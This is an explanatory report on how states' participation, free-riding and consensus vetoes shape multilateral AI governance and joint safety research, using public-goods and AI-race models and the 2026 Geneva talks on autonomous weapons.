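# How States' Participation and Obstruction Shape Multilateral AI Governance and Joint Research

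## The forums, the research programmes and the choices open to a state

Multilateral AI governance is the effort of three or more governments to agree on how people should develop, use and restrain artificial intelligence. Governments pursue it in UN bodies, at summits, through treaties and in smaller groups, and the results range from short statements of shared hopes to legal duties. Some governments also run joint research initiatives, in which they split costs or lend staff, data and computers to assess what AI can do or to test particular models. Both depend on the choices of individual states, which have many options besides agreeing or refusing.

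AI governance is a young but already crowded field. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that more than 40 types of AI governance instrument exist worldwide and that most of the governance is voluntary.

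### The main bodies

| Body | Who belongs | How it decides | Does its output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, with its scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | All 193 UN members; 40 experts sit on the panel | Majority vote, or no vote if nobody asks for one | No |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 128 parties | Consensus | A protocol binds the states that consent to it; conference reports do not bind |
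| AI summits (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to endorse the declaration | No |
| REAIM summits on military AI (The Hague 2023, Seoul 2024, A Coruña 2026) | Governments that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to endorse | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council members, the EU and other states that join | States negotiate the text, then each decides whether to ratify | Yes, for parties, once in force |
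| OECD and its Global Partnership on AI | OECD members and other countries that join the AI work | Consensus | No; the AI principles are a recommendation |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Consensus | No; companies report voluntarily |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founders: nine countries and the EU | Institutes agree on joint work | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Shanghai | 38 founding states by November 2026 | Procedures in its founding agreement | The agreement binds states that ratify it, once in force |

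The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, set up the two new parts of the UN track. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days. Two co-chairs write the closing summary, so delegations don't have to negotiate a final text.

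The resolution also excludes military matters from the work of both bodies it created, which leaves weapons to two other forums. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits whose declarations governments can choose whether to endorse.

Joint research differs from negotiation in what it needs from states. A research programme can go ahead without most governments' approval, but it needs money, staff and access to the systems it studies, all of which an unwilling state can withhold. The UN panel pools expertise, while the safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, pool methods and staff time. Other groups share hardware or projects. Chatham House cites the EU's AI Continent Action Plan as an example of shared computing.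 It also cites Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 collaborative research projects with Latin American and African partners.

### Endorsing, signing and ratifying

When a country endorses an AI declaration, it gives political support but takes on no legal duty, so a later government can drop the commitment without breaking any law. News reports often say that a country "signed" a declaration, when in most cases it endorsed one.

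Signing a treaty goes a step further. The signatory accepts the text as settled and must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the terms. That duty comes with ratification, usually after a vote in the national legislature, and only once the treaty is in force. The 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties involving international organisations, in the copy hosted by the Organization of American States (OAS), defines a "party" as a state or organisation that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force.

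The gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it can be long. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU signed that day. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), part of the proposal that the EU "conclude" (ratify) the convention, is dated 3 June 2025, nine months later. Under its minimum-participation clause, the convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

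WAICO moved faster, at least in its host country. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In November, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported that founding membership had reached 38 and that China had become the first to ratify.

Whether an agreement is legally binding is separate from how much it requires of states. WAICO's agreement is a treaty, yet Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports an assurance that membership will not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development. A voluntary summit pledge to test models before release could require more of a government.

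### Consensus and majority voting

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. States don't have to voice support for the text, but any one of them can veto it, even if the rules never use that word. The CCW works this way. It has 128 parties that can each exercise this veto, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

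The UN General Assembly can outvote an objector. Most resolutions need a simple majority, while the UN Charter requires two thirds for a few important matters. Both are shares of the yes and no votes, so abstentions don't count. Any member can ask for a recorded vote, which publishes each state's position, but often none does. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, though its rules did not require it, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

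Governments tolerate being outvoted in the Assembly largely because its resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations, so majority voting is not simply the better rule. Where a text might create legal duties, states want either a veto over the wording or the freedom not to ratify, and in the CCW they have both.

The UN Security Council is the main exception, since its fifteen members can make decisions that bind every UN member. The Charter itself gives the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom a veto each. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, the NYU Center on International Cooperation reports. The meeting was a briefing, and members were far apart on what should follow. Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Council that talks between countries about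 AI must not "drift toward global governance".

### Nine choices

A state can take one of nine approaches to any of these bodies, listed here roughly from most to least helpful to the body.

1. Lead. The state proposes a body, hosts it or drafts its texts. China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its seat. Small states can lead too: diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue.
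2. Contribute. It gives money, staff, data or computing time. Resolution 79/325 invites voluntary contributions to the panel and the Dialogue, on condition that donors make them public.
3. Join without contributing. If others carry the cost, this is free-riding: any government can read the panel's annual report whether or not it helped to pay for it. For a poor country it may be the only way to take part, and the resolution encourages donors to cover travel for developing countries.
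4. Join and dilute. The state stays in the room and trades its agreement for weaker wording. At the CCW conference in Geneva in November 2026 Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the parties settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.
5. Block. Under a consensus rule one objection will do. Russia had begun that same week by blocking the conference's agenda.
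6. Vote no. Where a majority decides, the objector goes on the record and the decision passes anyway. The United States did this in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's experts.
7. Stay away. A government declines an invitation, or attends and does not endorse the result. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit at which President Xi Jinping promoted WAICO.
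8. Leave. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would quit UNESCO, the UN agency behind a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, at the end of 2026.
9. Found a rival. The state builds another body where it has more say over the members and the agenda.

People will disagree about what belongs under the last heading. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see WAICO as a sign of China's ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Both descriptions can be true, because an organisation can declare support for the UN and still draw attention and money away from it.

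The options are also less distinct in practice than they look in a numbered list. Dilution works best when everyone knows that the state could block, because a delegation that can vote no but cannot block has much less bargaining power.

### One state, several answers

Governments vary which of the nine choices they make from forum to forum. Russia let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in 2025, signed up as a founding member of WAICO in July 2026, and four months later obstructed the talks in Geneva. Its objection mattered in Geneva because the talks required consensus, whereas in the General Assembly it would have been one vote among 193.

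The United States has been just as selective. It takes part in the G7 process and the OECD's work, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it opposed a mandate for treaty talks in Geneva. It sent an adviser from the White House science office to address the Global Dialogue, and Tanner and colleagues class this as working-level participation. It also leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit.

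Smaller states also mix their choices, and may have more to gain from doing so. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil was one of seven countries that led the push for a binding weapons treaty in Geneva, alongside Austria and Mexico, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists it among WAICO's founders. A state's conduct in one forum is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in the next, because its choice can change with the subject, the other members and, above all, the decision rule.

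### Why two states weigh more than the rest

The United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%, according to the UN panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues. All other countries share the remaining 10%. Computing power is only a proxy for who builds the best models, but developers need such machines to train and run advanced AI at scale. An agreement that both countries ignored would not cover about 90% of this computing power.

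Neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to accept strict limits. In a separate analysis, Chatham House argues that the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both countries.

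That seems right for treaties with inspectors, but less clearly so for more modest agreements. The two governments did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation counts it as one of three current tracks of AI governance, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal processes. Other governments also have leverage. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, which helps explain why Pax Silica's organisers wanted the Netherlands to sign and Taiwan to endorse its principles.

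### The 118 states outside

Many countries, by contrast, have no part in most of these talks. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined participation in seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 of 193 states took part in none of them. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles, declarations from the Global Partnership on AI and from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, a G7 ministers' statement, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention.

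Most of the 118 are in the global South. They include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 states in the group of Western European and other states took part in at least one initiative. Worldwide, 21 countries took part in exactly one.

Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven items in the sample. One of those items was a G7 statement, so no other country could have been party to all of them, which makes this half of the finding weaker than it looks. The count of 118 does not have that problem, but it depends on excluding UN instruments and purely regional efforts. It also measures only formal participation, and a country can sign a declaration without having influenced its text.

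The count also does not distinguish states that refused an invitation from states that never received one. "Stay away" is a choice only for governments that could have taken part, and states cannot apply to join the G7.

Since 2024, more states have been able to take part in AI governance forums. The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members. Several participants in a discussion recorded by Tanner and colleagues called it the first genuine opportunity for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

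## Why a state joins, stays out or free-rides

Opening a forum to all 193 governments does not give any of them a reason to pay for its work. Much of what AI governance could produce is a public good, which means that nobody can stop others from benefiting and that one user's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. If researchers publish a reliable way to test whether a model is safe, every country can use it, including free-riders that paid nothing.

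The temptation to free-ride, and the harm it does, depend on how contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of all contributions (a summation good). In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) analysed two alternatives. The level of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as in a chain where each person looks after one link. The level of a best-shot good depends on the largest contribution, as when many people try for one prize and a single success is enough.

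Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to act, and a state that acts gives up 8 units of benefit. With the summation good, each state that acts gives each of the ten 3 units, itself included. With the weakest-link good, every state gains 20 units, but only if all ten act. With the best-shot good, every state gains 20 units as soon as one acts. Each cell below gives the net result for a state that acts, then for a state that does not.

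| States that act | Summation good | Weakest-link good | Best-shot good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | −5 / 3 | −8 / 0 | 12 / 20 |
| 3 | 1 / 9 | −8 / 0 | 12 / 20 |
| 9 | 19 / 27 | −8 / 0 | 12 / 20 |
| 10 | 22 / – | 12 / – | 12 / – |

### When contributions add up

No state contributes to the summation good alone, because it would give up 8 to gain 3. This is true whatever the others do, so if ten governments decide separately, none contributes and each gets 0. If all ten contributed, each would be 22 better off, for a total gain of 220.

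A treaty can secure part of that 220. Suppose the states that join choose together what is best for them as a group. Two members would each give up 8 to gain 6, so they would do nothing. Three members would each give up 8 to gain 9, so they would act. With k members, each gains 3k, so the smallest coalition worth having is three, the smallest k for which 3k is at least 8.

Three is also the largest coalition that lasts. If one of three members leaves, the other two stop acting and the leaver loses its net gain of 1. If one of four members leaves, the other three carry on, and the leaver's net gain rises from 4 to 9. Economists call a coalition internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A coalition of three meets both conditions. Its members net 1 each and the seven outsiders get 9 each, for a total of 66.

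The economist Scott Barrett developed this logic for environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that a treaty no third party can enforce does little good when many countries share the resource. The simple version used here comes from Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*. When z states act, each state that acts gets dz − c and each state that does not gets bz. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d. In the ten-state example, b and d are both 3 and c is 8, so c/d is about 2.7 and three states act. The result does not depend on the total number of states, so three would still act among 193 such states.

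The result rests on strong assumptions. All states are alike, each acts fully or not at all, and each can see what the others do. Members maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Barrett also deliberately assumed that everyone who signs complies, to show that free-riding remains a problem even if no state breaks a treaty. Later economists relaxed several of the other assumptions. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, a review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), the founding models typically produced treaties with two or three members without extra incentives, and a common variant allows at most four.

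This means treaties attract the most members when there is least to gain. If the cost of acting rises from 8 to 26, nine states join, because with only eight members each would bear a cost of 26 for a benefit of 24. If all ten states acted, each would gain only 4, or 40 in total, and the nine-member treaty achieves 36 of that. This is 90% of the possible gain, compared with 30% for the three-member treaty, but the possible gain is much smaller. A long list of signatories to an AI agreement is therefore poor evidence that the agreement achieves much.

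Governments deal with each other for decades, so they could punish free-riders later, but that would also hurt the states doing the punishing. Suppose all ten states have joined and one leaves. The other nine could threaten to stop acting too, but they would then go from 19 each to 0. The leaver can work this out and will expect them to carry on. In the coalition of three, the threat is believable because the remaining two would lose 2 each by continuing. Barrett argues that larger coalitions need some other penalty that members would actually impose, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

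Whether a state leaves a coalition also depends on how far ahead it looks. The calculation so far assumes that a state considering leaving expects the other members to stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe an alternative in which states foresee the departures that their own would trigger. In the ten-state example, a state that left a coalition of six would trigger two more exits. It would then receive 9 outside the remaining coalition of three, compared with 10 as a member of the six, so it stays. By the same reasoning, a coalition of nine can hold together. Foresight makes these larger coalitions possible but does not ensure that they form.

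A state can join a treaty and still free-ride. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that when states negotiate by consensus, every state with a stake may join and each may still provide too little, because a more demanding treaty would require penalties that nobody would carry out. He adds that a broad but shallow treaty can be better for its members than a narrow and deep one, particularly where the total cost falls as more states take part. AI declarations that dozens of governments endorse, but that require little of any of them, look much like broad but shallow treaties.

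### When one hold-out spoils the result

States have no incentive to free-ride on the weakest-link good. If nine states act, the tenth nets 12 by joining them and gets 0 by refusing. But a state that acts loses 8 if any other state does not. Universal action and universal inaction are therefore both stable.

The choice therefore depends on how confident a state is that the others will act. If p is the chance that all nine others act, acting yields 20p − 8 on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.4. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to act for p to reach 0.4. If each were 80% likely to act, all nine would act only 13% of the time. With 193 states, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to act.

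Reassurance helps more than punishment when a state hesitates to join for fear that others won't cooperate. It has less to fear if it can check what the others are doing. A minimum-participation clause, like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, also protects it from acting alone, because the treaty doesn't take effect until enough states have ratified it.

Hirshleifer describes each contributor to a weakest-link good as having a veto over the total. The veto follows from the nature of the task, so it exists even without a consensus rule. If one of the ten states values the good at 5 instead of 20, it will not contribute 8, and the good fails for everyone. The other nine stand to gain 12 each, or 108 in total, so they could easily cover the 3 it would lose. A hold-out that knows this can ask for much more than 3, and may even pretend not to care about the good.

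Hirshleifer found that, on balance, weakest-link goods are less underprovided than summation goods, and best-shot goods are more so. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with participants who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. Contributing in sequence probably made cooperation easier than it would be for governments, which often have to commit before they can see what others have done.

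### When one success is enough

With the best-shot good, one state contributes 8 and gains 20, and the other nine gain 20 without contributing. Their free-riding does no harm, because a second contribution of 8 would add nothing.

Every state would still prefer to be one of the nine that wait, so all ten may end up waiting. Suppose they cannot coordinate and each acts with the probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. That probability is about 10%, so there is about a 36% chance that none of them acts.

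A larger problem arises when the task costs more than it is worth to any single state. If acting cost 25, no state would do it alone, even though the ten together would gain 200. That helps to explain why underprovision is worst for goods of this kind. It is also the best economic argument for joint research, because splitting the cost ten ways reduces it to 2.5 each. But splitting the cost makes free-riding possible again. If one state refuses to pay, the other nine will still want to go ahead at about 2.8 each, so the state that refuses does not risk losing the benefit.

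### Sorting the work on AI

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, applied the three types to AI. They treat common standards for assessing safety as depending on the sum of many contributions. Their weakest-link case is basic safety capacity and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI. Their best-shot case is a technical breakthrough, for instance in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. These classifications are suggestions more than findings, and real tasks are often harder to classify.

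Published safety research looks like a best-shot good when it yields one decisive method, and like a summation good when progress comes from hundreds of small results. Whether states will treat it as a public good at all is more disputed. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer can also make them more powerful. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may help people oversee AI but also help them build riskier applications. Testing protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues place evaluation in both categories because some evaluations require sophisticated AI.

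A government that competes with its partners has further reasons for caution. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than the government itself, expose sensitive technology or give a hostile participant a chance to do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic about certain topics, including some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, which gives neither company much competitive advantage. Both views seem right, so negotiators have to assess the research topic by topic.

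Incident reporting is closest to a summation good, but it can also be a weakest-link or best-shot good, depending on how common the failure is. Each report of an AI failure adds to what everyone knows, while the embarrassment and commercial damage fall on the country that reports, so one would expect too few reports. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI monitoring with disease surveillance, in which a single blind spot can let an outbreak spread. If only one country has seen a particular failure and it keeps quiet, it is the weakest link, because the others get no warning. If the same fault turns up in several countries, one honest reporter is enough, as with a best-shot good.

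Stopping the spread of dangerous models is the clearest weakest-link task. If one country lets a developer release a model that helps people make weapons, copies can reach every other country. Companies can also move work to the countries with the loosest rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

People disagree about how many states a halt depends on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work on AI that far surpasses humans. It says the halt must cover all countries, but expects the United States and China together to be able to bring other developers in or suppress their work. If that is correct, each of the two mainly has to trust the other. In the ten-state example, a state needed each of its nine partners to be 90% reliable, but if it has only one partner to worry about, that partner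 needs to be only 40% reliable. The claim about the United States and China is plausible while they dominate the world's AI computing power, but less so if advanced models become cheap enough for many others to build.

### Unequal states

Real states differ from one another, unlike the ten in the example. Suppose one state is much larger and gains 12 instead of 3 from each state that acts. It will provide the summation good on its own, for a net gain of 4, and the nine small states will each receive 3 without acting. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument about NATO in 1966, saying that the largest ally tends to carry more than its share of the burden because it has the most to lose if nobody does.

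Olson calls a group "privileged" when a member has enough at stake to provide the collective good even if no one else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might do this for AI safety, for example by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They also warn that powers acting separately may provoke each other into racing. A smaller country benefits when great powers provide the good, but has little say in what they provide.

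Inequality can also draw the wrong states into a treaty. Grabisch and colleagues cite a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large environmental coalitions form only if they include countries that contribute little to solving the problem. The AI equivalent would be a ban on training very powerful models, joined mostly by states that cannot train them. At least for now, these states would give up nothing by joining, and their promises would change little.

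Not every state that stays out is a free-rider. Some would gain nothing from the public good that members provide, and others cannot afford their share. Barrett argues that penalties are acceptable only against states that are free-riding. For poorer countries, the Montreal Protocol combined the threat of sanctions with payments that covered the cost of complying.

### Racing for advantage

In all three public-goods cases, a state is no worse off when its neighbours benefit, but in a race, one rival's gain can be another's loss. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, extra teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill.

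They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other, so openness could make a race more dangerous. In the weakest-link case, states are reassured when they learn that their partners are acting, but in a race they may learn that a rival is close behind. Joint testing or data-sharing between competitors could therefore either reassure them or increase the danger.

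Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a state will deploy a risky technology before it knows how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds off unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are bitterly hostile, it may not wait. How dangerous a technology is can therefore depend on the political relationship between two competitors as well as on the number of competitors.

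### A 2026 model of a pause

Whether two rivals would stop racing depends partly on how bad they think the worst outcome would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad it would have to be for them to stop. In their model, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (the winner has no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss of C, which can be greater than 1. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while a winner that paused has none.

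A state's chance of winning the race depends on the capability gap with its rival and on technological uncertainty, σ. Racing while the rival pauses multiplies the state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). For two equally capable states with σ at 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance from 50% to about 82%.

For these two equal states, with W at 1, the formulas give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption".
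- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. They call this "Trust".
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. They call this "Safe Harmony".

A fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. In an example where the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The laggard races to catch up, while the leader pauses because it would still win about 62% of the time.

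At low values of C, the states in the model are stuck in much the same way as the states that would not contribute to the summation good. In the Trust range, they face a weakest-link problem, where each is willing to hold back but does not want to do so alone. Doubt about the technology also makes a pause easier. When σ doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because rushing improves the odds less.

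Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The argument is logically sound, and it counters the common claim that racing is always the rational choice. But in the model, when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the prize. That is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence, so the thresholds at which a real ban would serve a state's interest could be quite different.

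The evidence that governments are moving towards the Trust range is also thin. It consists of open letters, opinion polls, and government actions such as the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of safety institutes. These show concern about AI, but they don't show how leaders weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The team expects that adding more states would shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

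The model leaves out inspectors and cheating, so it does not cover how an agreement's design affects the incentive to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on chips that could enforce limits themselves, proposes judging an agreement by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning. An agreement that relies only on verification may do badly on this test, because a member can keep its full capacity and then break away suddenly.

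### Motives outside the arithmetic

No government is a single decision-maker, so domestic politics can end cooperation even when the country's interests have not changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that safety cooperation takes years or decades, while elections often bring in leaders who put competitiveness first. If a country has a 90% chance of keeping a commitment through any one election, it has an 81% chance of keeping it through two. Partners in a weakest-link task have to consider that risk before they spend anything.

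Prestige gives states a reason to join, and especially to lead. A government that hosts a summit or an organisation's headquarters gets recognition that others cannot share, so they cannot free-ride on it. In the summation case, acting leaves a state 5 worse off than not acting, so a state that valued the prestige of acting at more than 5 would act alone. Governments may also join because they don't want to be conspicuous by staying out. Barrett lists the desire to behave as others do among the forces behind consensus treaties. That desire helps to attract participants, but it is not a good way to get a demanding text.

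Access to technology is a more material reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI, and a place in a shared laboratory might also attract them. The paper also identifies market access as an incentive. The EU's AI Act keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU's internal market, and a similar rule in the United States and China would give other states a strong reason to sign.

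Access can also hold together a deal between rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states falls within a limited range. The leader must also be willing to share, which is difficult if the discoveries the lagging state wants would also help it compete.

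But states also fear being bound. Blomquist and colleagues report that states are particularly reluctant to accept authority above their own, and that developing countries worry that safety requirements will slow their access to AI and the growth it might bring. Climate negotiators faced the same worry about industrialisation and responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries accept heavier duties.

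States' good record of keeping treaties may even strengthen this fear. Barrett calls the record exemplary, but notes that governments may comply because breaking a treaty would damage their reputation, or because they sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway. Either way, a government that expects to keep its word has good reason to read an AI treaty carefully before signing, and to prefer a weaker text or none.

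## The consensus veto in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The Geneva talks on them have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide everything by consensus, from the wording of a mandate to the day's agenda. This rule gives a strong position to any government that prefers weak rules on these weapons, or none.

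### How one objection limits the text

In a hypothetical example, possible texts fall on a scale from 0 (no new text) to 10 (a strict, binding treaty). Each state has a preferred point on the scale and dislikes a text more the further it lies from that point. Of the 128 states, 100 prefer 8, 27 prefer 4, and one prefers 1.

If a majority decides, the text is set at 8. Under consensus, a text passes only if every state likes it at least as much as having no text. The reluctant state will accept anything up to 2, since a text at 2 is as far from its preferred point as no text. The other 127 states prefer a text at 2 to no text, so 2 is the strongest text that can pass.

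Winning over the moderates doesn't help, because the limit would still be 2 even if all 27 preferred 8. If the reluctant state came to prefer 0, no text could pass. The majority can improve the result only by changing what that state wants or what it expects to happen if the talks fail. It might accept more than 2 if it thought the others would otherwise write a treaty elsewhere.

A deadline weakens the majority further. If the talks collapse, the reluctant state ends up 1 point from its preference, while the majority ends up 8 points from theirs. This gives the majority more reason to make late concessions and the reluctant state more reason to wait for them. The reluctant state can also understate its limit, because nobody else can check it.

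Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement" (article quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Many multilateral bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW cannot.

### From the first talks to the expert report

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and began meeting the next year. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to government delegations from every party. The group produced eleven guiding principles in 2019. But the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty at their 2021 review conference, a larger meeting they hold about every five years.

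In 2023 the parties to the CCW gave the group a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). This meant drafting the building blocks of a possible agreement, which could be a treaty or a text with no legal force. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Of these states, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties.

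The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned delegations earlier in the year not to go on a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the outcome was in doubt on the final day because of American and Russian opposition. But the group adopted its report, and its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that it had done so by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country had chaired the talks, called the result positive news and an important step (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

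Løvold calls the report "heavily watered-down" and the process "death by a thousand paper cuts", and links to a Washington Post article of 26 September on how the United States and Russia weakened the effort. An automatic United Nations transcript of the final day supports a more mixed judgement.

That day the chair put on record how the group understood its working description of an autonomous weapon. The description covers systems based on what they can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count even if its maker designed it for human control. The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". A particular enemy formation that soldiers pick out themselves is a specific group, but a system still counts as autonomous if soldiers give it only a category of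 target and it decides which objects in that category to attack. Narrower wording on either point could have excluded many weapons, so the delegations that wanted a broad description got some of what they wanted.

The same transcript also shows how little a state may concede when it joins a consensus. Turkey said it was ready to accept the report, but that the elements created no new legal duties. Where the text said that states "must" do something, Turkey took this to describe duties that each state already had, and it noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. It did not read the references to human control as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon, and it said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

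All 128 parties could therefore agree on the report while disagreeing about what it required. This isn't unusual in diplomacy and can keep difficult talks going. But the disagreements that the September text had obscured resurfaced ten weeks later, when the review conference had to decide what the elements were for.

### The dispute over observers

The conference had to deal with a dispute over who could speak before it could discuss weapons. The EU has taken part in CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted to restrict such statements. At the parties' 2024 meeting, it had already made its consent to the rules of procedure conditional on limits for observers, according to Reaching Critical Will, a project that monitors disarmament talks. The project also reports that the 2025 meeting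 used a shortened format without a general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

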